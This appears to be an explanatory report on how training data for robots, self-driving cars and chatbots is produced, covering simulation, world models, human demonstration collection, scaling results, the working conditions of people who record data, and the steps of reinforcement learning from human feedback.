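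A policy from GIGAFLOW also can't run directly on a car's cameras, because it needs exact positions and speeds, which hardly any on-board sensors can supply, according to *Pictura* (2026). Rendering realistic images would slow the simulator far too much, so *Pictura* draws only the boxes, lanes and lines from the driver's viewpoint. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) also trains from simple rendered views. At least one company, PlusAI, has adopted self-play for a commercial product. Its *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the method as part of how the firm trains autonomous lorries.

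### Learned world models

A world model learns from recordings to predict what happens next, so engineers don't have to write the physics by hand. As a simulator, it takes a starting scene and the policy's action, generates the next moment of sensor data, and repeats.

Waymo built its world model on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D scenes and was trained on a very large collection of videos. Waymo then trained it further to produce lidar points as well as camera images. The model can therefore generate scenes that few if any Waymo cars have encountered, such as an elephant in the road. Engineers control the result by setting the car's movements, by placing lanes, signals and other road users, or by describing the weather and time of day in words. They can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded.

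One use of a generative driving model is to test whether a car that gave way could safely have gone first. Engineers start from the recording, change the car's action and let the model generate the rest. The accuracy of the result depends on how well the model predicts the other driver's response, and realistic video is not evidence that the prediction is right. Waymo's announcement of its system includes videos but no measurements of how closely the predictions match real events. For rare situations, such as an elephant on the road, there may be no real events to compare them with.

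Generated scenes also lack an advantage of ordinary simulation, because a physics simulator stores the position of every object, while a world model produces images and points. Developers know where they told the model to put a car, but they presumably need an auto-labeller to locate everything else.

Training on video is attractive in robotics because video is much more plentiful than robot data, which is scarce. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, cites V-JEPA 2, which Meta trained on more than a million hours of internet video and then on 62 hours of unlabelled robot video. The model succeeded in 80% of attempts to pick up and place objects in laboratories that weren't in its training data. That is impressive for so little robot data, but a 20% failure rate is too high for most jobs.

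### Adding simulated demonstrations to real ones

Simulation can also multiply demonstrations for robots. Maddukuri and colleagues tested how much this helps a team that has only a few real ones. They used 50 real demonstrations per task for a robot arm in a kitchen and 20 for a humanoid robot at a table.

To make simulated demonstrations, people first performed each task in the simulator, 100 times for the arm and 10 times for the humanoid. A program called MimicGen, or a version of it for two-armed robots, cut these recordings into segments, such as reaching for a cup, each tied to one object. For a new scene with the cup in another place, the program moved the segments to fit and joined them. This produced 10,000 demonstrations per task for the arm and 1,000 for the humanoid.

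The simulated tasks used the same robot, goal and kinds of object as the real ones, but did not copy the room exactly. The team also tried existing simulation data not designed for these tasks. The table gives the success rates on the physical robots.

| Task | Real data only | Plus matched simulation | Plus existing simulation | Plus both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm: counter to sink | 44% | 67% | 58% | 72% |
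| Arm: counter to cabinet | 38% | 72% | 53% | 72% |
| Arm: close cabinet door | 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Humanoid: move a cup | 65% | 95% | 80% | 85% |
| Humanoid: milk to shelf | 50% | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| Humanoid: pour a ball | 65% | 85% | 70% | 90% |

The average rises from 45.3% with real data alone to 83.2% with both kinds of simulation. Much of this gain comes from the cabinet door, but without it the average still rises from 52.4% to 79.8%. Smaller differences in the table are weaker evidence. The humanoid's results are all multiples of five, which suggests around 20 attempts per task, so 85% and 95% may be only two attempts apart.

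Simulation also helped with objects that were missing from the real demonstrations. When the team replaced the humanoid's cup with different cups and other objects, success rose from 10% with real data alone to 80% with matched simulation added. For the arm, the gain on new objects was smaller, from 33% to 50%. Simulation still helped in a separate test with a larger set of 400 real demonstrations.

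The mixture matters as well. Training minimises a weighted sum of two errors,

L = α L(sim) + (1 − α) L(real)

where α is the share of training examples that come from simulation. *HyperSim* (2026) uses the same formula and treats α = 1 as the case with no real data. For the cup task, with 20 real and 1,000 simulated demonstrations, an even split was a poor choice and α = 0.99 worked best. If the recordings are about equally long, an even split uses each real one fifty times as often as each simulated one, so the policy can easily memorise the 20 real recordings. At 0.99, it uses each real one about half as often as each simulated one. Going further was harmful: as α rose to 0.999, success fell from 95% to 60%.

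### Why policies fail outside the simulator

The sim-to-real gap is the loss in performance when a policy moves from a simulator to the real world. Contact between objects is a major cause. When a gripper closes on a box, the result depends on friction, weight and how the cardboard bends. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) lists these among the properties that engineers can't measure cleanly, along with the behaviour of cables and deformable tools. To find where the simulator is inaccurate, World Labs runs the same sequence of movements on the simulated and physical robots, without corrections along the way, and compares where the objects end up. Engineers can then adjust the simulator until the two agree, a process called system identification. They can also randomise the properties they can't measure, or add real demonstrations, as Maddukuri and colleagues did.

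Sensors cause a different kind of failure, because a policy that has learned the right movement may still interpret the scene wrongly. Maddukuri and colleagues measured the effect of camera mismatch by rendering their simulated demonstrations from the simulator's default camera position instead of one that roughly matched the real camera. Success fell from 67% to 56% on the arm's sink task and from 95% to 70% on the humanoid's cup task. The match didn't have to be perfect, since the humanoid's real camera had a fisheye lens and the simulated one did not.

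In driving, sensor errors can make a test unfair. The benchmark nuPlan builds its scenes from auto-labelled recordings, so the scenes contain the recordings' errors. GIGAFLOW's policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 of these scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged nine unavoidable because of sensor noise or impossible starting positions, with another road user appearing inside the policy's car. Developers can prepare a policy for imperfect sensors by adding noise and hiding some objects during training, as GIGAFLOW does.

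The third cause is unrealistic behaviour by other road users. In Waymax, the GIGAFLOW policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. The researchers attributed 104 of these to cars controlled by the simple driving formula, for instance when one swerved into the policy's car. They found that another 78 began with two road users already overlapping, and judged that the policy could have avoided only the other five. They published videos of the collisions so that others can check these judgements.

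Those errors made the policy look worse than it was. The opposite error is more dangerous, because simulated drivers who always brake will make a reckless policy look safe. Developers reduce the problem by varying how the simulated drivers behave and by using some human driving data, but neither method guarantees that the simulated drivers will make the mistakes people make.

### Walking and handling objects

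Robots have transferred walking skills from simulation to the physical world more easily than most object-handling skills. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, describes how the robotics company Figure trained a walking policy in simulation and put it on a real robot. Figure says the robot walked "with no tweaks or changes". Lee adds that this strategy works less well for many other tasks.

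The usual training method for walking suggests why. It has two stages, according to lecture slides from Stanford (2026). A "teacher" policy first learns by reinforcement in simulation, using information a real robot wouldn't have, such as the shape of the terrain and which feet are touching it. A "student" policy then learns to imitate the teacher using only recent readings from the robot's joints and motion sensors. The student has no camera, so differences between simulated and real images can't affect it, and engineers mostly have to model the robot's body and the ground.

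Training for whole-body movement can follow the same pattern. Shi's *From Sim2Real 1.0 to 4.0 for Humanoid Whole Body Control* describes a project that fitted more than 10,000 recorded human motions to a humanoid's body. The researchers tested these motions in simulation, using a policy with full knowledge of the simulated robot, and removed the ones the robot couldn't perform. They then trained a student policy that used only information available on the real machine.

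A robot that handles objects usually has to see them, and every new object has its own shape, weight and surface. Maddukuri and colleagues note that liquids and soft materials remain difficult to simulate accurately. The reward may also be harder to write than it is for walking, where "move forward without falling" covers much of the task. Packing a box well, for example, needs a more detailed definition.

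The difference may be shrinking. World Labs reports that its policies learned complex handling tasks with no real training data, then ran for hours on physical robots. The phrase "no real training data" needs qualifying, because the company builds the simulation for each task from recordings of the real robot, its surroundings and demonstrations of the task.

### The dispute over simulation

In 2026, robotics researchers disagreed about how much a general-purpose robot needs simulation. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder argues that robots will develop as language models did. Language models first learned to imitate huge amounts of text, which taught them to make confident guesses. Reinforcement learning then made them more reliable by scoring whole attempts at a problem. Vedder sees the same tendency to guess in robots trained by imitation, and considers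 it impractical for people to correct a robot's mistakes on every new task until it is reliable. Vedder therefore concludes that robots will need reinforcement learning, and is highly confident that it will take place in traditional simulators built from real scenes.

In April 2026, the company Generalist said its GEN-1 model showed that high levels of skill were possible "without requiring large teleoperation or simulation datasets". The model had learned mainly from data recorded by people wearing devices, and it reached 99% success on several simple tasks after about an hour of robot data for each.

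The two positions are closer than they seem, since Generalist also used reinforcement learning. GEN-1 is good evidence that a robot can master some tasks without a large simulation dataset. It doesn't show that this approach is the cheapest or that it will work for harder tasks, and Generalist acknowledges that not every task it tried reached 99%. Vedder's argument relies heavily on an analogy between robots and language models. A language model can attempt a mathematics problem in the same setting where people will use it, but a simulated robot practises in an approximation of the real world.

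Others prefer robots to practise in the physical world. Physical Intelligence, another robotics company, uses reinforcement learning from experience and prioritises real-world deployment, according to Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*. Zhang and Anwar, researchers at the University of Southern California, also argue for reinforcement learning on real robots. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton and Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake" because the world is far more complex than any simulator.

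A direct comparison could settle much of this. Researchers would start with one pretrained model and a list of new tasks that neither side had chosen, including some with cloth, cables or liquids. One group would improve the model by reinforcement learning in simulation, another by reinforcement learning on physical robots, and a third by collecting more demonstrations. Each would have the same budget, including the hours people spent building simulations, resetting objects and repairing robots. If simulation worked best only on rigid objects, Vedder's prediction would be too broad. If it worked best across the list, Generalist's result would show only that developers can avoid simulation if they accept worse results for the same budget.

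The final tests would have to be long. A robot that succeeds 97% of the time still has about a 5% chance of completing 100 attempts without a failure, so 100 straight successes can't reliably show that a robot's success rate is 99% rather than 97%. The researchers should also check whether policies that did better in simulation did better on the physical robots. World Labs says its simulations predict how policies will rank on physical robots. If that holds for tasks and robots outside the company, developers could use simulation to choose between policies even where they prefer to train on real data.

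## Collecting demonstrations for robots

A language model can learn from ordinary web pages because the text contains the correct answer each time the model predicts the next word. The web has no comparable data for robots, because imitation learning needs a record of the movement as well as the images. A cooking video shows a hand slicing an onion but doesn't record where the hand was in space or how hard it pressed.

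*Open-HumanWAM* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how much it helps to learn from hand movements as well as video. One model trained on 1,000 hours of first-person video to predict only what the camera would see next. A second model trained on the same footage and also learned to predict the wearer's hand movements for about half of it. Both then trained on the same robot demonstrations and attempted tasks in a simulator. Against unfamiliar backgrounds, the first model succeeded in 13.0% of attempts and the second in 34.8%. Training longer on video alone hardly changed the first model's score.

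Recordings made with robots do include the movement, but there are few of them. *HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by many of the same researchers, put the entire public supply at roughly 20,000 hours. For DROID, a well-known collection, 50 people recorded 350 hours over twelve months, an average of seven hours each. Developers therefore also record people directly, using handheld or wearable grippers, or head-mounted cameras.

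### Teleoperation

In teleoperation, a person controls the robot remotely while a computer logs what the robot does. Some operators move a small copy of the robot's arm, and others wear a virtual-reality headset and hold controllers. In *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026), the operator of a robot with fingers wore wrist trackers and gloves that recorded the pose of the fingers. The robot copied the movement, and cameras on its head and wrists filmed the result.

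For each demonstration, someone sets out the objects, the operator performs the task, and the computer saves the images, joint positions and commands with matching timestamps. Then someone puts everything back. Developers also have to remove bad recordings. *JoyAI-RA 0.5* (2026), which describes a robot model from the Chinese retailer JD, lists checks for long pauses, extreme values and commands that don't match the movement that followed.

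The advantage of teleoperation is that it records commands the robot can carry out, along with images from the robot's own cameras. However, the operator usually can't feel what the robot is touching. Generalist also blames delays and poor visibility for the slow, halting movement that teleoperation tends to produce. *Unlocking In-the-Wild Loco-Manipulation with Robot-Free Egocentric Demonstration* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports times for four tasks that involve both walking and handling objects, such as carrying a pillow to a bed. A demonstration took 62.1 seconds on average by teleoperation and 39.7 seconds when a person did the task directly.

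An hour of teleoperation contains less activity than an hour of human work. In the *HumanScale* data, 100 hours of robot recordings contain about 8,000 separate movements, compared with about 45,000 in 100 hours of human video. *HumanScale* attributes this to idle time and slow robot arms, though some of the difference may come from how each set of recordings is divided into clips.

Teleoperated recordings also tend to look alike. A humanoid robot and its control equipment are hard to take into a shop or a stranger's kitchen, so most demonstrations happen in a laboratory, at the same few tables.

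### Hand-held and wearable grippers

People can record demonstrations without a robot by using a hand-held version of its gripper. The Universal Manipulation Interface, a 2024 design, is a hand-held gripper with a camera attached. The user squeezes the gripper to pick things up. Software works out the gripper's path from the camera's changing view and built-in motion sensors, and it measures how far apart the fingers are. If the robot has the same gripper and camera, its view of the task will look very much like the recording, and the finger movements will need almost no conversion.

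The user also feels the weight and resistance of objects through the handle, which makes it easier to work at a natural speed. Generalist collects most of its data with low-cost wearable devices, which it says help it record fast, fluid work. The company has built its own hardware and shipped thousands of robot hands to new regions, but its announcements give few details of the design.

The software can lose track of the gripper when the camera faces a blank wall or something blocks the lens. People can also reach round corners or twist their wrists in ways the robot's arm can't follow, so developers have to check each path against the arm's limits. A two-fingered gripper rules out tasks that need five fingers, such as tying a shoelace in the usual way, and a seamstress could hardly do her normal job while holding one.

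### Egocentric video with hand tracking

Egocentric video is first-person footage from a camera worn by someone at work. The camera leaves the hands free, so people can record while doing their ordinary jobs. In *EgoVerse*, Punamiya, Kareer and colleagues gathered 1,362 hours of video from 2,087 people. Their university partners used 75-gram glasses with side cameras that can follow the hands after they leave the main camera's view. Companies built their own head-mounted rigs. For everyone else, the team offers a system that needs only an iPhone and a head strap.

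The video contains no measurements of the hands, so software must estimate them. In JD's process, a program first finds the hands in each image and fits a standard three-dimensional hand model to them. Another program uses fixed features of the room to estimate how the camera moved. The system then gives each hand path a confidence score, based on how visible the hand was and whether the path is consistent over time. Finally, it cuts the video into short steps and describes each in words, including which hand acted and on what. JD uses only high-confidence paths to teach movement. It uses other good footage to teach how scenes change when someone handles things.

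Much of the raw material fails such checks. *Open-HumanWAM* kept 50,000 of its initial 104,289 hours of video. It dropped hands that were out of view, cut recordings wherever the estimated hand or camera position suddenly jumped, and discarded clips in which the hands were still for too long.

A camera can't measure force or touch. A person may grip an egg and a jar lid with much the same motion but very different pressure, and the video will barely show the difference. *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (易, 2026), a report on the Chinese market for this footage, lists the lack of force and touch among the footage's main limits, along with the difference between human and robot bodies.

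### Converting human movement to robot movement

The camera moves with the wearer's head, which distorts the apparent movement of the hands. Suppose someone leans 10 centimetres towards a cup while reaching 10 centimetres forward. The hand stays at the same distance from the camera and seems not to have moved. Punamiya and colleagues correct for this by expressing every hand position relative to where the camera was at the start of the movement:

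p′ = T(t)⁻¹ T(t+i) p(t+i)

p(t+i) is the hand's position relative to the camera i steps later, and T gives the camera's position and orientation in the room at each moment. T(t+i) converts the hand's position into room coordinates, and T(t)⁻¹ converts those into coordinates relative to the camera's starting position and orientation, which recovers the 10-centimetre reach.

For a two-fingered gripper, the *Open-HumanWAM* team uses the distance d between the tips of the thumb and index finger:

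g = (d − d(closed)) / (d(open) − d(closed))

The gripper value runs from 0 (closed) to 1 (open), and the program limits values to that range. If the fingertips in a dataset are 2 centimetres apart when the hand is closed and 10 centimetres apart when it is open, a gap of 6 centimetres gives a value of 0.5, which is a half-open gripper.

A robot with a full hand needs more detailed demonstrations. Zheng and colleagues track 21 points on the human hand and search for the joint angles that bring a 22-joint robot hand closest to the same pose, without bending any joint too far. Policies trained with wrist movement alone did badly, often gripping tools too weakly or closing the hand too soon. Copying only the fingertips worked better but was unreliable, because a small error at a fingertip could produce an impossible position for the rest of the finger.

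Datasets also describe the same movement in different ways. One may measure height upwards from the camera and another downwards. *Open-HumanWAM* tested whether this matters by training two models on the same 1,000 hours of data from four sources, one with the movements converted to a single system and one with them left as they were. In tests with new backgrounds, conversion raised the success rate from 43.2% to 52.2%.

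Shi and colleagues convert the images as well. A person's eyes are higher than the robot's camera, so they estimate the depth of each part of the picture, redraw the scene from the robot's height and fill in the gaps. They could not fully solve the problem of rotation, because the angles of a human wrist do not clearly correspond to those of a gripper. Their robot remained imprecise at tasks that depend on turning the hand.

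### The usual order of training

Training often starts with a large amount of human data, continues with a little data that pairs people and robots, and ends with a few demonstrations of the job the robot will do. *EgoScale* follows this order.

The human data includes 20,854 hours from homes, shops, workshops and factories, and covers 6,015 tasks. It teaches the model how hands approach and handle things, although the estimated movements are noisy. The paired data covers 344 tabletop tasks. For each, people made about 30 recordings with their own hands and 5 by teleoperation, with the cameras in matching positions. That added about 50 hours of human data and only 4 hours of robot data. Finally, the team collected 100 teleoperated demonstrations of each target task, except for rolling up a shirt, which needs less precision and had 20.

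The paired data helped a great deal when demonstrations were scarce. Given one robot demonstration and 100 matching human ones, a model trained in both earlier stages folded shirts with 88% success and unscrewed water bottles with 55%, while models that had skipped either stage failed.

Punamiya and colleagues found something similar with much less data. They kept the robot demonstrations fixed and added human recordings. Neither eight hours of varied footage from several laboratories nor human footage that matched the robot's task and setting gave a significant gain by itself. Combining two hours of each helped, and the benefit grew as the team added more of the varied footage. One of their three robots got worse at loading a grocery bag when they added human data. The researchers suspect that this robot's body forced its operators to use a different technique from the one people use.

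More human data can also reduce the number of robot demonstrations needed. In the *Open-HumanWAM* simulations with new backgrounds, a model trained on 5,000 hours of human video and 5 robot demonstrations per task did better than one trained on 50 demonstrations and no human video.

### How loss falls with more hours

The simplest way to judge a dataset is to train on it and measure the model's prediction loss, which is how far its predicted movements are from the real ones in recordings it has never seen. The *HumanScale* team did this with 100 to 5,000 hours of human video. After each model had trained further on 1,500 robot demonstrations, they tested its predictions of the robot's movements. The results roughly follow

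L = a − b ln D

where L is the loss, D is the number of hours, ln is the natural logarithm, and a and b are constants that the researchers fit to the data. Doubling the hours gives

a − b ln(2D) = a − b ln D − b ln 2

so each doubling lowers the loss by the same amount, b ln 2, or about 0.69b. The first doubling, from 100 to 200 hours, costs 100 hours of video. Doubling from 5,000 hours costs another 5,000 and buys the same improvement.

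On tasks missing from the robot demonstrations, the loss fell from 0.0234 at 100 hours to 0.0204 at 5,000. That is 5.6 doublings, so each doubling lowered the loss by about 0.0005. At that rate, halving the remaining loss would take about 19 more doublings, or some 3 billion hours of video. This illustrates how slowly the loss falls when it follows a logarithm, but it is not a forecast, because the formula has support only up to 5,000 hours.

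Zheng and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to between 1,000 and 20,000 hours of data and got L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln D, with a nearly perfect fit. They define D in hours, but it is probably in thousands of hours, because otherwise the loss, a squared error, would be negative above about 3,000 hours. In either case, each doubling of the data lowers the loss by about 0.002. That is about four times the drop in *HumanScale*, but it doesn't show that their data is more valuable, because their loss measures error in predicting people's hand movements and the loss in *HumanScale* measures error in predicting a robot's arm movements.

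Generalist uses a different formula for its own data, the power law L = (D(c)/D)^α, where D(c) and α are constants. Each doubling of the data divides the loss by 2^α, so the loss falls by a fixed proportion instead of a fixed amount and never reaches zero. The two curves can look much the same over a limited range, and their predictions differ most for datasets far larger than any that exist.

*HumanScale* also compared human and robot data at equal hours. With 5,000 hours of each, the two did about equally well on familiar tasks, with a loss of 0.0067 for human data and 0.0071 for robot data. On unfamiliar tasks human data did better, with a loss of 0.0204 against 0.0254. Increasing the robot data from 100 hours to 5,000 made almost no difference on unfamiliar tasks, where the loss stayed near 0.025. This is probably because the human video came from many homes and workplaces, while the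 robot data came from a limited number of laboratories. The result therefore applies more to existing robot recordings than to robot recordings in general.

### From lower loss to completed tasks

A model can have a low loss on recorded demonstrations and still make a robot drop a cup. Loss is an average over every moment of a recording, and in most moments the hand is just moving through the air, while success may depend on the half second in which the fingers close. The loss test also starts each prediction from a position that a person reached, whereas a robot working alone has to continue from wherever its last mistake left it.

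Zheng and colleagues therefore also tested real robots. Across five tasks, including separating one card from a deck and moving liquid with a syringe, the average score rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of human data to 0.71 with 20,000 hours. The models that predicted hand movements better also did better on the robot. The score includes partial credit, so 0.71 doesn't mean the robot finished 71% of its attempts. For example, picking up a single card earns 0.5 even if the robot never gets it to the holder.

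*Open-HumanWAM* measures success by counting completed tasks. Its main tests use a simulator with 50 tasks for two-armed robots and 50 demonstrations of each task. Success rose in one version of the model.

| Human video | New backgrounds | New backgrounds, lighting, clutter and table height |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.2% | 7.7% |
| 100 hours | 49.1% | 21.5% |
| 5,000 hours | 62.4% | 32.2% |
| 50,000 hours | 73.2% | 42.9% |

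Success also rises logarithmically here, and going from 5,000 to 50,000 hours of human video added about 11 percentage points in both columns. In scenes that matched the demonstrations, however, success was 87.9% without any human video and between 87.4% and 89.0% with it. Human video mainly helped this model handle scenes that differed from the demonstrations. The team reports results from the best saved copy of the model for each setting, so the figures are slightly high.

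The researchers found the same pattern on a physical robot, which they tested on cup stacking, towel folding, putting things in a drawer and tidying a desk, with ten attempts per task. Human video raised average success from 57.5% to 87.5% under the original conditions. When they changed the tablecloth or the lighting, a model without human video succeeded once in 40 attempts, and a model with it succeeded 27 times.

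The team also compared human and robot data by success rate. With 5,000 hours of each and new backgrounds, human data gave a success rate of 52.3%, compared with 45.6% for robot data. Even 1,000 hours of human data did slightly better than 5,000 hours of robot data. At 100 hours, robot data did slightly better in unfamiliar scenes. These success rates are stronger evidence than the difference in loss, although they come from a simulator.

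All of these robots still needed demonstrations of the target task. Without them, a version trained on 14,600 hours of robot data succeeded in 20.0% of attempts across 20 physical tasks. Adding 45,900 hours of human video raised the success rate to 30.5%, which is still far too low to be useful in a kitchen.

### Variety

Demonstrations of many tasks by many people are more useful for training robots than many hours of one person repeating one task. To separate the effect of variety from that of volume, *Open-HumanWAM* builds two series of datasets that start at 100 hours and grow to the same final 5,000. In one series, the smallest dataset covers 62 tasks in 222 scenes, and larger datasets add variety as well as hours. In the other, every dataset covers all 2,288 tasks and 2,953 scenes, so extra hours only add more examples of the same tasks and scenes.

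Success rose faster in the series that gained variety, by an extra 4.7 percentage points for each tenfold increase in hours when the backgrounds were new. Both series end with the same dataset, so the one that gained variety must start with a lower success rate. This implies that with 100 hours of filming, recording thousands of tasks briefly would give a success rate about 8 points higher than recording 62 tasks at length.

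Shi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a physical humanoid. They kept the number of demonstrations fixed and varied how many places the human demonstrations came from. In a place the robot had never seen, it scored 57.5% with robot data alone and 82.5% with human demonstrations from three scenes. Punamiya and colleagues found that, once they had a moderate amount of footage, new scenes helped more than extra footage from the same scenes. They measured this by predicting human movement, so the finding still needs testing on robots.

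### GEN-0 and GEN-1

Companies have reported the largest-scale results. In November 2025, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* described a model trained on 270,000 hours of people handling objects in thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces. The dataset was growing by more than 10,000 hours a week. Generalist found that more of this data improved results on all 16 groups of tasks it tested. The model still needed plenty of data for particular tasks, and the best results came from models with more than 550 hours of this task-specific data, which reached up to 99% success in some cases.

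GEN-1 followed in April 2026, trained on over 500,000 hours of data. Like GEN-0's, its base model was trained without robot data, so it had to learn both the robot's body and the task from about an hour of robot data per task. Generalist published success rates for three tasks.

| Task | No general training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing a robot vacuum cleaner | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding a box | 13% | 81% | 99% |
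| Packing a phone | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The first two columns of results compare versions of the same model, and the average rises from 19% without general training to 64% with it. This is good evidence that the data is valuable. The further rise to 99% has several possible causes, because GEN-1 also had more computing power, new training methods and reinforcement learning.

All these figures are the company's own. Generalist also says GEN-1 folded boxes 200 times in a row without help. At a success rate of exactly 99%, that would happen only about 13% of the time, so either the true rate is higher or the company showed one of its better runs. The tasks are repetitive jobs at a fixed workstation, where a customer could plausibly use such a robot, but they are much narrower than housework.

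Other companies are collecting on a similar scale. According to 易, Nvidia used more than 400,000 hours of first-person video to train GR00T 2, and average progress on 72 tasks rose from 50% to 70%.

### Whether robot data has to come first

Physical Intelligence's *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (2025) reports that adding human video to the training data roughly doubled a robot's performance on four tasks that the robot data only partly covered. The company started with a model that had already learned from many kinds of robots, then added the human video late in training and treated the human hand as another robot arm. In one task, the robot data showed how to put eggs in cartons, but only the human video showed how to sort them by colour.

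The model gained little from human video if it had first been trained on little or no robot data, and it gained more as the robot data became more varied. Physical Intelligence found that the model's internal representations of images of human hands and robot arms overlapped more after broader robot training. The model had apparently learned to treat the two as versions of the same thing.

GEN-1 shows that a company can do without this robot training, at least for some tasks. The two findings are compatible because the companies used different amounts and kinds of human data. Physical Intelligence took a finished model and trained it further on video and estimates of hand positions. Generalist trained from the beginning on half a million hours of data from wearable devices, which probably record movement more accurately than a head-mounted camera. GEN-1's result may therefore not apply to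 a developer with a modest collection of ordinary video.

### Filming at work and at home

Demand for footage has created a large new kind of piecework. *An F1 aerodynamicist just raised $55m to teach factory robots* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the data arm of the start-up microagi pays 20,000 people in 15 countries to film themselves working. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) reports that Memories.ai has launched a platform for gig workers with cameras and says its customers include three leading AI laboratories. JD plans to collect 10 million hours in two years with the help of up to 600,000 people.

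Some of this work takes place in people's kitchens. In August 2026, the robot maker Figure opened an app called Index that pays people to film themselves cooking and tidying. By October, its founder said, people in 112 countries had uploaded 37.5 million videos. The equipment can be as simple as a phone on a strap. The wearer has to keep both hands in view, which means looking down at the work throughout. Punamiya and colleagues designed standard sessions for laboratories, in which a person repeats one task five to ten times in about five minutes and moves the objects between attempts.

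A camera worn on the forehead records whatever the wearer looks at, including letters, screens and children. The wearer can agree to this, but a housemate or visitor may not have been asked. *HumanScale* includes privacy review among the steps that footage must go through before training. If reviewers delete every clip with a bystander in it, robots will get less practice at working around people, a skill they will need in homes.

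In factories, even the person wearing the camera may not have agreed to the recording. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes Shoba Kirubakaran, who packs aprons at a textile factory in Karur, India. Managers had told her to wear a camera three times, and she learned from NPR's reporter what the footage was for. A sewing-machine operator in China told 易 a similar story. Her factory handed out head cameras and offered a small hourly bonus, and many of her colleagues knew little more than that. This is unfair to the workers and bad for the data, because workers who don't know what a recording is for have no reason to keep their hands in view or mention that the camera has slipped.

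The other problem is boredom. The Los Angeles Times article *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes Fernando Flores, a robot operator who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee. Early repetitions teach the robot something because the cup is never in quite the same place. By the afternoon, a tired operator is likely to be repeating the same movement or getting careless. People paid by the hour to film themselves also have an incentive to choose an easy chore and repeat it. Collection platforms reject unusable footage, but a clear video of someone folding a towel for the five-hundredth time is still usable, even though it adds almost nothing to the training data.

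Developers try to remove such repetition after collecting the data. JD's software groups similar recordings of the same task, then keeps the best of each group along with any that show an unusual method or setting. It judges quality partly by how smoothly the hand moves. This is a sensible way to filter out careless work and tracking errors, but it may also discard the few examples of a person recovering from a mistake, because someone who fumbles a cup and catches it moves jerkily.

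## Rating model answers, and how that differs from labelling roads

Some behaviour is hard to demonstrate but easy to judge. Few people could steer a one-legged simulated robot through a backflip, but almost anyone can watch two attempts and pick the better one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on this. People compare a model's outputs, a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the first model then learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

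In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do that backflip with 900 comparisons, which they made in less than an hour. For the standard tasks, they mostly hired contractors, who read a sentence or two about the goal and then compared pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds, taking three to five seconds per choice on average. Each robot task took 700 comparisons and each Atari game took 5,500. The policies did nearly as well on the robot tasks as ones trained on the true score, but results on the games were mixed.

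The comparisons had to continue throughout training. When the team collected them only at the start, one policy for the table-tennis game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so its rallies were very long. The reward model had been trained only on early, clumsy play and had learned just part of what makes a good game.

### From prompts to a trained chatbot

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to general text requests. Their model, OpenAI's InstructGPT, was a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors produced the data, after a screening test that included recognising harmful answers.

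The first step is to collect prompts, the requests that users type. Most of OpenAI's prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions of the model. Contractors had to write the first prompts, because customers rarely sent plain instructions to a model that couldn't yet follow them.

Contractors then write sample answers as demonstrations, and the model learns to imitate them just as a robot policy imitates a teleoperator. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts for this step.

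Next, the model generates several answers to each prompt in a new set, and raters compare them. OpenAI used 33,000 prompts and had raters rank between four and nine answers at a time from best to worst. Ranking four answers gives 6 pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, so the whole set contains roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons. To save money, OpenAI usually had only one rater judge each comparison.

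The fourth step is to fit the reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns a number, r. A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, connects these numbers to the raters' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.2. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that a rater will prefer A with probability 1/(1 + e^−1), or about 73%. The training error for each comparison is −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the answer the rater chose. The error is 0.31 if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks B. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the total error.

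Only the difference between scores matters. Scores of 5.2 and 4.2 would also give 73%, so a high score doesn't mean an answer is good in itself. OpenAI shifted the scale so that the contractors' own sample answers averaged zero.

People sometimes click the wrong button even when the choice is obvious. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that a rater chooses at random 10% of the time. This lowers the prediction in the example above only slightly, from 73% to 71%. But for a score difference of 5, the prediction drops from 99.3% to 94.4%, so one careless click on an easy pair distorts the reward model less.

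The last step is to train the policy. It answers more prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores each answer, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody rates these answers, so the policy could drift towards strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. To limit this, developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the model that learned from the sample answers:

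r(answer) − β ln(p(new) / p(start))

Here p(new) and p(start) are the probabilities that the new and starting models give to the answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy under this formula multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e^(d/β), where d is the difference in their scores. Small differences in score can therefore have large effects on behaviour. With β at 0.1, a difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds by 2.7, and a difference of 1 by about 22,000.

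Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the original GPT-3 85% of the time. They also preferred the answers of a smaller InstructGPT model, with less than a hundredth as many parameters, to GPT-3's. In tasks that required the model to stick to a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

### How far raters agree

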